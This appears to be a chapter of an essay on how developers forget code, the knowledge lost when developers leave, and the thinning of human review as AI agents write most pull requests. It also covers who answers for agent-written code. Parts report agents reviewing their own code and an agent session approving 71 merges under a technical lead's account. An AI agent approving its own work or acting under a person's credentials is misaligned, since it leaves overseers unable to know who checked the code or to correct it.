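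*Do You Remember This Source Code?* (Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of active contributors to ten open-source projects. Of the 722 invited, 60 gave usable answers. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without opening it, rated how well they still knew it, from 1 (barely its purpose) to 9 (its purpose, use and structure). The researchers treated these ratings as 10 to 90 per cent and took the date of the developer's last change from the project's history.

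They then compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885:

R = e^(−t/s)

Here R is the share of knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the last change, and s is the memory strength, the number of days after which 37 per cent remains.

Among the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day, the median memory strength was 65 days. At that rate, half of the knowledge is lost after 45 days. Two people in this group who had changed their files about nine days earlier rated them an 8, while four who had changed theirs an average of 206 days earlier rated them a 1.

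The curve did not fit developers who had kept returning to a file. One developer, who had changed a file on 43 days, still rated their familiarity with it at 9 after 151 days away, although with a memory strength of 65 it would have fallen to about 10 per cent on the curve. Across all 60 developers, familiarity correlated at 0.67 with the number of days on which they had changed the file, and at 0.55 with the share of its current lines that they had written. Returning to code probably refreshes the memory, but the correlation may also arise because teams give changes to whoever knows the file best.

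The figure of 65 days is a rough estimate. Krüger and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they compared with the curve, so the good fit is not an independent test. When they asked developers directly how long it takes to forget half of a file, the median answer was 30 days, which implies a memory strength of 43. All of these figures depend on developers' judgments of their own memory.

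*What Developers (Care to) Recall* (Krüger and Hebig, 2020) describes a follow-up that tested memory directly. The researchers asked 17 developers, most of whom worked on small systems, about their own code, then went through the code with them to check the answers. On average, 80 per cent of the answers were correct. Developers did well on what a file was for and which data it changed. They did worse on details of single methods, such as the parameters a method needs, where 55 to 75 per cent of answers were correct. Fewer than half could say how long a file was or when it had last changed.

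Krüger and Hebig found no significant relationship between whether developers answered questions about code correctly and how long ago they had last edited the file, though the study did not fit a forgetting curve. Developers' ratings of their own knowledge did not correlate significantly with their scores either, which is a reason to doubt the 65-day figure. But with 17 people, the study could have detected only a strong correlation between the two.

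The two studies are easier to reconcile if people forget a program's details sooner than they forget how it works. A small experiment supports this. In *Field Experiment of the Memory Retention of Programmers Regarding Source Code*, Fekete and Porkoláb (2023) had 16 master's students find and change one line in a small C++ library, then repeat the task two months later. When the students were asked to pick from a list the names that had appeared in the code, they chose about as many wrong names as right ones. Yet the 12 students whose times were recorded in both sessions took about 10 minutes on average the second time, down from 25. They may have remembered the solution to this task and little else about the library, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new change.

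### Whether people who use AI forget faster

Programmers who use AI could end up knowing less because they learn less while producing the code, because they forget it sooner, or both. The experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* helps to tell these explanations apart because the same students took a memory test twice. Besides asking for a line of code, the researchers asked the 55 students nine other questions about the tasks and their solutions, right after the session and again 48 hours later.

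| | Straight after | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score with ChatGPT | 41% | 39% |
| Average quiz score without AI | 53% | 52% |
| Could recall no line of their code, with ChatGPT | 24% | 41% |
| Could recall no line of their code, without AI | 4% | 4% |

The students who used ChatGPT apparently had lower quiz scores because they had learned less to begin with. Nearly the whole gap existed by the end of the session, and the groups did not differ significantly in how fast they forgot.

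Two days is too short to rule out faster forgetting, though. With a memory strength of 65 days, in two days people lose only about 3 per cent of what they know. If the ChatGPT users had forgotten at twice that rate, their average on the second quiz would have been about one point lower, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Taking the first quiz may also have helped both groups remember. The lower half of the table shows some sign of faster forgetting with ChatGPT, but the change amounts to five students, and the share who could recall a line accurately fell more in the group without AI.

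### When other people change the code

Ada's knowledge can also go out of date while her memory stays perfect. Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, estimated how much this matters by asking seven professional developers to rate 246 pieces of code, such as classes and methods. A 5 meant that the developer could reproduce the code without looking, a 3 that they would have to investigate first, and a 1 that they knew nothing about it. The researchers then used regression to find which facts from the project's history went with higher ratings. The part of their formula based on authorship, which other researchers call the degree of authorship, is:

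score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the code and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of later changes by the same developer, and AC is the number of changes by other people. *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2019) uses the same coefficients. The original formula also included a term for how much the developer had recently opened and edited the code, but that term's effect fell just short of statistical significance.

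A first author's score starts at 3.293 + 1.098 = 4.39. If other people then make 100 changes and the author makes none, the score falls by 0.321 × ln(101) = 1.48, to 2.91. The author goes from nearly being able to reproduce the code to having to investigate it. Because the drop is logarithmic, the first ten changes account for more than half of it. Avelino and colleagues stop counting someone as an author below 3.293, and a first author who never returns falls below that by the thirtieth change at the latest. To make up for 100 changes by others, the author would have to make about nine.

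These scores are a weak guide to what any one person knows. The formula, including the term for recent activity, explained only a quarter of the variation in the ratings. It also gives a score of 3.293 to someone who has never touched a piece of code, if nobody else has changed it. This is probably because Fritz and colleagues asked only about code that each developer had recently viewed or worked on. In a later test by Avelino's group, degree of authorship identified the maintainers of files about as well as simple counts of commits or lines.

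When agents write the changes, the score depends almost entirely on whose name is on the commits. Suppose Ada created a file by hand and agents then changed it 100 times. If the commits credit the agents, her score is 2.91. If they carry her name, they count as her own later changes and raise her score to 20.8, though the scale ends at 5. The formula was based on developers who had typed their changes, and it doesn't give a meaningful score for changes that a person asked an agent to make and may only have skimmed.

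Developers also can't easily keep up by watching what others do. At the company where Fritz and colleagues did most of their research, a developer created or changed about 19 pieces of code on an average day and received colleagues' changes to more than 1,000. Krüger and colleagues asked the 60 developers in their study how closely they tracked other people's changes to their files, and the answers had almost no correlation with familiarity (0.04). The researchers suspect that some developers had only read the notifications. They would expect reviewing the changes to help, but they did not measure it.

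### When people leave

When a developer leaves, a project can lose what that person knew about hundreds of files at once. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) measured this loss in Google's Chrome browser and in a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. Every quarter, the researchers used Git's "blame" to see who had written the current lines of each file. They called a file abandoned once at least 90 per cent of its owners had left.

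The risk measures come from finance, where banks estimate how much they could lose in an unusually bad period. At Avaya, the mean loss was 209 files and the median 130. The threshold for the worst 5 per cent of cases was 642 files, about three times the mean, and the average loss in those cases was 797 files. A manager who plans for the average quarter will therefore be unprepared for one in which several central people leave.

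Rigby and colleagues also looked for developers who could take over abandoned files, using tables that linked developers to files and files to one another. Someone who has worked on an abandoned file, or on files connected to it, is a sensible candidate, but they may not understand the file or have been given responsibility for it.

Like the truck factor, the count of abandoned files treats a file's authors as the people who know it. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a post about the study on the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, expresses doubt that changes to files accurately capture who knows what, but offers no better measure. Nassif and Robillard add in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* that a departure may cause a loss of knowledge if the remaining developers do not understand the decisions of the person who left. An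 abandoned file may still be well understood if several colleagues have reviewed it closely.

Many projects have little protection against losing knowledge when a developer leaves. In *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects*, Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2026) examined 80 large open-source projects. They found that in most of the long-lived ones, more than 80 per cent of the submodules (folders of code) had a single main author, who could differ from one folder to the next. A project with dozens of active developers can still have many folders in which one person wrote at least half the code.

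Agents distort the count of abandoned files much as they distort the truck factor. If an agent is recorded as the author of a file's lines, the file will not count as abandoned while the agent's account is in use, even after everyone who commissioned or reviewed the code has left. If a developer is recorded instead, the file counts as abandoned when that developer leaves, even though the reviewer may know the code better.

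### An illustration for a reviewer

None of the studies described here tested over time how much reviewers of agent-written code still knew about it. A simple calculation can show how forgetting, replacement and reading might combine, but its inputs are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose Gil reviews the changes to a component that agents mostly write. Each month, his understanding changes as follows:

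K′ = s(1 − f)K + fr

K is the share of the component's code that he understands at the start of the month, and K′ is the share at the end. During the month, agents replace a share f of the code, which reduces the share he understands to (1 − f)K, and he retains a share s of that. He also reads a share r of the new code carefully, which adds fr.

Gains and losses eventually balance, and K settles at fr ÷ (1 − s(1 − f)). If each month Gil retains 95 per cent, agents replace 10 per cent of the code and he carefully reads 40 per cent of the new code, K settles at 0.04 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.28. If he carefully reads only 20 per cent, it settles at about 0.14. The decline is gradual, so if he understood all the code at the start, he would still understand 39 per cent after a year in the first case and 27 per cent in the second.

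| Monthly retention (s) | Code replaced each month (f) | New code read carefully (r) | K settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The calculation assumes that the component stays the same size, that agents are as likely to replace code Gil understands as code he doesn't, and that he forgets all of it at the same steady rate. It also assumes that he fully understands the code he reads carefully and understands none of the rest. Gil never rereads old code, investigates a failure or asks an agent to explain something, which is why he would settle at 69 per cent even if he read every new line carefully. Real reviewers do some of these things, which would increase what they know, but they also read code carefully without fully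 understanding it, which would reduce it.

A retention of 0.95 is high compared with the results of the forgetting studies. Krüger and colleagues found a memory strength of 65 days for people who had changed a file on one day. That implies a monthly retention of only 0.63, and K would then settle below 0.10. A regular reviewer sees the same component repeatedly, so their retention should be higher, but none of these studies measured it.

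The fourth row of the table is closest to what happens when agents speed up. Gil reads as much code each month as in the second row, but agents replace twice as much, so his careful reading covers only 20 per cent of it. His understanding settles at 17 per cent instead of 28. To stay at 28 per cent, he would have to read about two thirds more code every month, or the team would have to slow the agents down.

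## Human review when agents multiply the changes

When agents speed up, Gil has to read more every month to keep his understanding from shrinking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what reviewers in that position did at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them.

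The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

### More changes for each reviewer

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues distinguished substantive reviews, which contain at least one comment written by a person, from silent approvals, which contain none. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a substantive review fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with a silent approval stayed at about half. The share covered by automated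 reviewers rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

The absolute numbers don't suggest that reviewers became less diligent, even though these percentages do. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The table applies the published shares to these counts. The shares are approximate, so the human-review rows do not add up exactly.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
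| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review, with or without a human one | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The figures for individuals in He et al. are consistent with this. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review at all, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

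Reviewers were not especially lenient with agents. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result by Zhong and colleagues, who found in 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A single agent change can therefore get slightly more attention than a human one, even though people review a smaller share of the whole code base.

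The overall wait came down because fewer changes got a substantive review, not because the company reviewed faster. Late in the study, it also began approving some changes automatically. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

This is only one company, and it is unusual because its target counted merged pull requests, which gave both authors and reviewers a reason to let changes through. A company that used the same tools without a target might have kept more of its human review.

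### What revert and fix rates can miss

He and colleagues looked for signs that the thinner review had let more faults through, and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-authored changes. In the seven days after merging an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another kind of change. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature there, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two figures was well within what chance could produce, and the same was true after 14 days.

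These measures would probably have shown a collapse in quality, but they could easily miss a smaller decline, partly because they are rates. If a company merges three times as many changes and the same fraction fail, its customers encounter three times as many failures. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other programs, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion.

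The test for follow-up fixes could also easily have missed a modest rise in genuine repairs, because authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of about 45 per cent of merges, whether or not the merge had caused a problem. He and colleagues had no record of which files each fix changed. They also counted only fixes by the original author within two weeks, which would exclude a case like Devin's faulty commit to Firecrawl, described earlier, which went uncorrected for 42 days until a maintainer noticed it.

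Revert rates leave out faults that developers correct with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that a developer using AI as heavily as people did in April 2026 opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, as they would have without it. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes cleared a backlog of old faults or repaired new ones, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

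In the study, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means that developers seldom used AI to undo a change. The figure doesn't measure how often they had to undo changes that AI had written.

Automated reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's reviewer found problems in 84 per cent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they indicate few false alarms but do not show how many faults the reviewer missed. Even if an automated reviewer found every bug, nobody on the team would know the code any better afterwards, which is a loss for ownership that no defect measure would detect.

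### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers at that company had more to review, and people elsewhere may also have changed how they reviewed as they saw more of agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev collection during the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The remaining reviews asked for changes or left comments without a verdict. About half of the reviewers approved a larger share in the later half, and 28 per cent approved a smaller share.

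At the same time, the average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting, so the increase does not show that people spent longer reading.

Yu and colleagues think the increase in approvals is best explained by habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to something after seeing it many times without anything bad happening. Reviewers may instead have been right to approve more, because the agents had improved or because reviewers had learned how good the agents already were.

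The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller. Approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approvals of agents' work rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise also followed each person's number of reviews more closely than the date, which would be odd if new versions of the agents had caused it.

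This last result is the best evidence that improving agents don't explain the rise in approvals, but it is not strong. Each person's review count rises as time passes, so the effects of experience are hard to separate from those of better agents, especially when half of these people had 17 reviews or fewer. Experience can also improve the code itself. Many people review work they asked an agent to do, so someone on their thirtieth pull request may be approving more because they have learned to write clearer requests.

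The main evidence for habituation is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting just as closely. But comments usually report problems, and a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong will approve the change without commenting. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if scrutiny stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of agents' code over time, and without one it is impossible to tell whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved. A study could test this by planting known faults in agents' changes and checking whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them than they used to.

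Whether reviewers read less out of justified trust or habituation matters for defects, since justified trust lets few extra faults through and habituation may let many through. It matters much less for knowledge of the code, because a reviewer who reads less learns less about what the agent wrote in either case.

### Changes with no recorded review

Yu and colleagues studied only reviews that took place, but many agent pull requests are never reviewed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review, by a person or a machine, for 61.4 per cent. AI agents alone had reviewed another 23 per cent, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing only about 16 per cent.

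In projects that had both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' and 30.8 per cent of the humans'. The comparison doesn't support blaming the low rate on indifference to agents' work, because these projects recorded little human review of either kind.

On agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of human comments were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 per cent on human pull requests. A reviewer can ask for such a fix after reading only the error message, so the request is poor evidence that they know the code.

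Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not reliably tell a silent approval from no review. The same rule would have lowered the measured share of pull requests reviewed by humans at He and colleagues' company in April 2026 from 68 per cent to about 21 per cent.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend in public GitHub projects that seems to contradict the idea that oversight is declining. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the figure for human pull requests, about 14 per cent.

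This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, because more of the agents' changes may now get a review while each review contains fewer comments. The company in He and colleagues' study moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because its output rose so fast.

Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' changes appear to get either more or less independent review than human changes, depending only on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human ones was 21.5 per cent. If Ada reads the request limiter that her agent wrote, she could count as its reviewer, since she did not write it, or as an author checking her own work. Her reading adds to what she knows, but review by a colleague would also give the team a second person who knows the limiter.

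### How reviewers read, and what they say they understand

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) is an eye-tracking study of whether people read code differently when they believe that AI wrote it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as generated by a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the supposed prompt. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so any difference in reading came from the label, not the code.

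Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by about 15 seconds (60 per cent) for a complex passage of 25 lines and 5 seconds (a third) for one of six lines. The increase was negligible for the simplest passages. The length of the jumps their eyes made between resting points did not change. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading, so people seem to have read in the same way but more slowly. Several said afterwards that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not confirm this.

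If anything, the label made people more cautious. In another survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners also reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, though they described checking them in largely the same ways as human ones. Neither result is strong evidence against habituation. Khojah and colleagues' participants had up to ten minutes for each short file, no queue of other work, and an eye tracker under the screen. The experiment measured reactions to a few labels in one session, so it does not show how someone reads agent changes after reviewing two hundred in a month. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not assess whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped.

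Developers report less care when they describe their ordinary work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Half agreed that they sometimes let an agent's code through without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six per cent worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, and 69 per cent said that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output.

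Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand. So were those who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22). Overload may lead developers to approve such code, but understanding less of the code may also make supervision harder.

The true share of people who approve code without fully understanding it could be higher or lower than half. The survey statement included a particular reason for doing so, so someone who did it for a different reason, such as meeting a deadline, might have disagreed. People may also be reluctant to admit it. But "sometimes" could mean once, and even before agents, few programmers fully understood every human-written change they approved. Wu and colleagues did not ask about approvals before agents, so their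 survey can't show how much of the problem is new. They also kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing suspected bots, duplicates and careless answers.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and benefits if human reviewers appear unable to cope. Only 26 per cent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fifty-eight per cent said that they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Yet 82 per cent said that developers at their organisations still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If these answers are roughly right, developers often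 review code manually without fully understanding it.

### What an approval shows about the reviewer

GitHub records which account approved a change, but an agent may have been using that account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes two weeks in October at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. All 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Manji made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, but did not record which, and GitHub's record looks the same for both.

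Even when a person approves a change, the approval doesn't show how they reviewed it. One of the two other engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the written review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Written comments are also less reliable evidence of human review when agents draft them. A study like He and colleagues' could easily count a comment that an agent drafted and a person posted as a substantive review, although they did filter out comments that followed a bot's template.

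The same engineer's approvals look alike in the history but involved very different amounts of work. On one change that had passed the automated checks, the engineer ran a test five times and saw it fail three times. Approving a change again after a routine update that left its content alone took "close to zero effort".

Some companies are also changing what an approval means. Anthropic advises teams to have automated reviewers examine every pull request, while people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Reviewers who work this way may keep part of what Naur called the theory of a program, because they still know what each part is for. They are less likely to be able to explain why a part is built one way rather than another, and the team will need that explanation when somebody wants to change it.

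The timing of an approval can still show that a reviewer did not read a change properly. If Gil approves a 900-line change 30 seconds after it appears, and had not seen it before, he cannot have read it properly. A longer gap does not show that he did, since he may have spent the time on other work. A comment is better evidence when it identifies a consequence that is not obvious from the changed lines, such as a customer whom Ada's new limit would wrongly block, because whoever worked that out understood that part of the code at the time.

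None of these researchers tested reviewers on code they had approved, so it is not known how much reviewers who approve without commenting typically understand, or how much more those who comment do. The closest evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues, who found that students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood their programs better than students who accepted them by sending the next request. A record showing only that the edits were accepted would not distinguish the two groups.

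## Who must answer for agent-written code

Suppose Ada's request limiter locks out a paying customer for a weekend. The repository shows that an agent wrote the change and Gil approved it, but not how closely Gil read it. Someone has to explain the failure, and the customer may want compensation. Who must answer for it depends on what developers accept as their job, on contracts and law, and on what anyone can later prove about who checked the code.

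### What developers feel responsible for

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had the same people program with an AI assistant at three levels of autonomy. The assistant gave minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and generated complete code at the high level. The experiment had 30 participants, according to Camargo's essay *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026).

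Participants felt less that they possessed the code with each increase in autonomy. They identified with it about equally at the low and medium levels, but much less at the high level. They felt less responsible for it at the medium and high levels than at the low one, though they felt some responsibility at every level. They also became less comfortable telling a technical reviewer that the code was theirs. Yet at all three levels they were about equally willing to accept accountability for the code in production and to be open about how they had made it.

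So people can feel less responsible for code and still agree to answer for it. But these participants risked nothing by agreeing, because no customer would be affected if their code failed. Camargo points out that people might describe their part in the code differently after a failure than after a success, and that testing this would require evidence of how they behave after failures.

A writing experiment suggests why people feel less responsible for AI-assisted work. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people do a writing task by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less ownership of the text, and this statistically accounted for the whole drop in how responsible they felt. The researchers assigned the tool but not the feeling of ownership, so whether lower ownership caused the drop in responsibility is less certain than the drop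 itself. If programming works the same way, the drop could be large. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students considered 45 per cent of their submitted code their own when they had used ChatGPT, and 81 per cent when they had not.

Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students in a software course who handed most of their work to agents. Each pair had a week to build an application with at least 100,000 lines of code. In a survey afterwards, the typical student claimed half of the project's ideas but only a fifth of its code, and reported reading 30 per cent of the generated code before committing it. One student wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer."

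Of the 33 students who answered, 17 felt responsible for the code's defects, but six of those 17 could not have modified the code without the agent. Owners like that would be poorly placed to handle an outage alone. Students who had read more of the code tended to feel more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.43). Within pairs, the student with more commits also tended to feel more ownership, but did not report knowing the code significantly better. Directing an agent may therefore make people feel like owners without teaching them much about the code. These students had a size target and a deadline, so professionals may well read more.

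In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 242 practitioners in August and September. Almost all agreed that developers need to be accountable for an agent's mistakes, even those who did not use agents. The researchers recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents worked in Germany, but the sampling alone is unlikely to explain such near-unanimous agreement.

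This agreement leaves open how much checking accountability requires. Ververs and colleagues also analysed the writings of four well-known developers who had adopted agents early. All four held that they answered for the result, whoever or whatever wrote the code. For Simon Willison, that meant delivering code proven to work. Mitchell Hashimoto relied on a final human judgement before release. Peter Steinberger looked after the architecture and verified only selected parts, so he could accept full responsibility for code he had never seen.

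*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) found a similar split. Participants saw responsibility as a human duty but attributed ownership to whoever defined the intent and guided the process. By that standard, Ada owns the limiter because she asked for it, even if Gil was the only person who read it.

### When the reviewer is an AI

Developers also take care because colleagues will look at their work. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers named their own standards, professional integrity, pride, and reputation. One said she cared more about her professional image than her salary, because a good image would eventually raise her salary.

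The researchers then ran four focus groups of five or six people. In the first hour, participants reviewed each other's code and began to describe responsibility as shared. One said that when he approves someone's change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author." In the second hour, a language model did the reviewing, and this sense of shared responsibility broke down. The same man said he would take the model's suggestions less seriously than a coworker's because "you cannot hold the model accountable." Another participant said that with a model as reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible."

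An AI reviewer therefore takes away a colleague who would have shared the blame and whose good opinion the author wanted. Authors who feel solely responsible might check their code more carefully, but those who no longer expect a colleague to notice sloppy work might check less. Alami and colleagues recorded what people said in a simulated review but did not measure how carefully they worked afterward. Participants also always had the AI review second, just after the human one.

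*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025), a later study with 20 engineers, found that feedback from a model seemed less emotionally difficult for people than criticism from a peer. Engineers who aren't busy defending themselves may find it easier to accept a correction. But embarrassment in front of a colleague also helps make people accountable.

The developers in these studies had written their own code. When an agent writes the code and another agent reviews it, Ada has less reason to be proud of the work and no colleague to impress with it. This is already common at the business software company that He and colleagues studied. For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and almost all of them expected language models to participate actively in review within five years. The researchers warn that this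 could erode accountability over time, but that is their forecast, and the survey did not measure it.

### What providers' terms ask of the user

A company that uses a coding agent has agreed to a contract with the agent's provider. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February. The providers usually gave users the rights to the output and, in return, made them responsible for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI's terms, for instance, assign the output to the user, who must check its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

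In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied 18 policy documents in August, including many from the same providers. The table combines details from both studies. Indemnifying someone means promising to cover their losses or legal claims.

| Terms | The user's duty to check output | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluate it for accuracy and suitability | OpenAI indemnifies some enterprise customers, unless they ignored or disabled safety features |
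| Anthropic, consumer | Confirm its accuracy independently | The user; Anthropic's liability stops at the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| GitHub, individual | Review, test and validate it before use | The user, including claims over products that contain the output |
| GitHub, volume licence | None stated in the three documents searched | The customer, for any agents it creates |
| Cursor | Evaluate the use of any suggestion | The user, who also indemnifies Cursor for some claims |
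| Replit | None stated | The user indemnifies Replit for losses from their use of it |

Liability caps can be very low. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, a freelancer who has paid $200 and loses a $20,000 contract because of a bug in generated code could recover at most $200. Larger customers may negotiate better terms, but neither study covers those contracts.

The duty to check varies more than the overall pattern does. Individual GitHub users have an explicit duty to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the documents that GitHub itself publishes for volume-licence customers, who are the most likely to run agents at scale. They did not retrieve the Microsoft product terms that those documents refer to, so the duty may be there. Other laws can also require a company to check its software even when its contract does not.

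Treude argues that making the user responsible was reasonable when a tool suggested a few lines and a developer looked at each one, but is harder to justify when an agent plans and carries out a large change, because the terms treat everything the agent does as something the user did. GitHub's terms still reflect the older approach. According to Farrag and Saber, the section on AI features describes "output" that a service returns and never uses the word "agent", while GitHub's product pages describe an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests.

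"The user" in these contracts is often a company. If Ada works under her employer's licence, the terms make her employer, not Ada, responsible to the provider. An article on LeadDev calls it uncertain whether the employee or the organisation should be responsible for code written with an assistant. Responsibility to outsiders is usually clearer, because employers generally answer for what their staff do in the course of their jobs. The terms don't bind the customer who was locked out, because the customer never agreed to them.

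### Copyright and product liability

OpenAI and Anthropic assign users their interest in the output, "if any", and under US law there may be none. The court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* held that copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office takes the view that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the result. A developer who substantially rewrites or creatively arranges generated code can have rights in that contribution, but code that an agent wrote and nobody altered may have no copyright owner.

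O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* describes how Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source on 31 March 2026. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, and one developer used an AI tool to rewrite the whole program in another language. Anthropic requested the removal of the copies under US copyright law. But its lead engineer had said that Claude wrote most of the program, so it was unclear how much of it was protected by copyright.

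A company can also infringe someone else's copyright with code that it does not own, so lacking a copyright does not reduce what it must answer for. Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* argues that models normally produce new text but may occasionally replicate existing open-source code. GitHub's terms make the user responsible for ensuring that a suggestion does not infringe anyone's rights.

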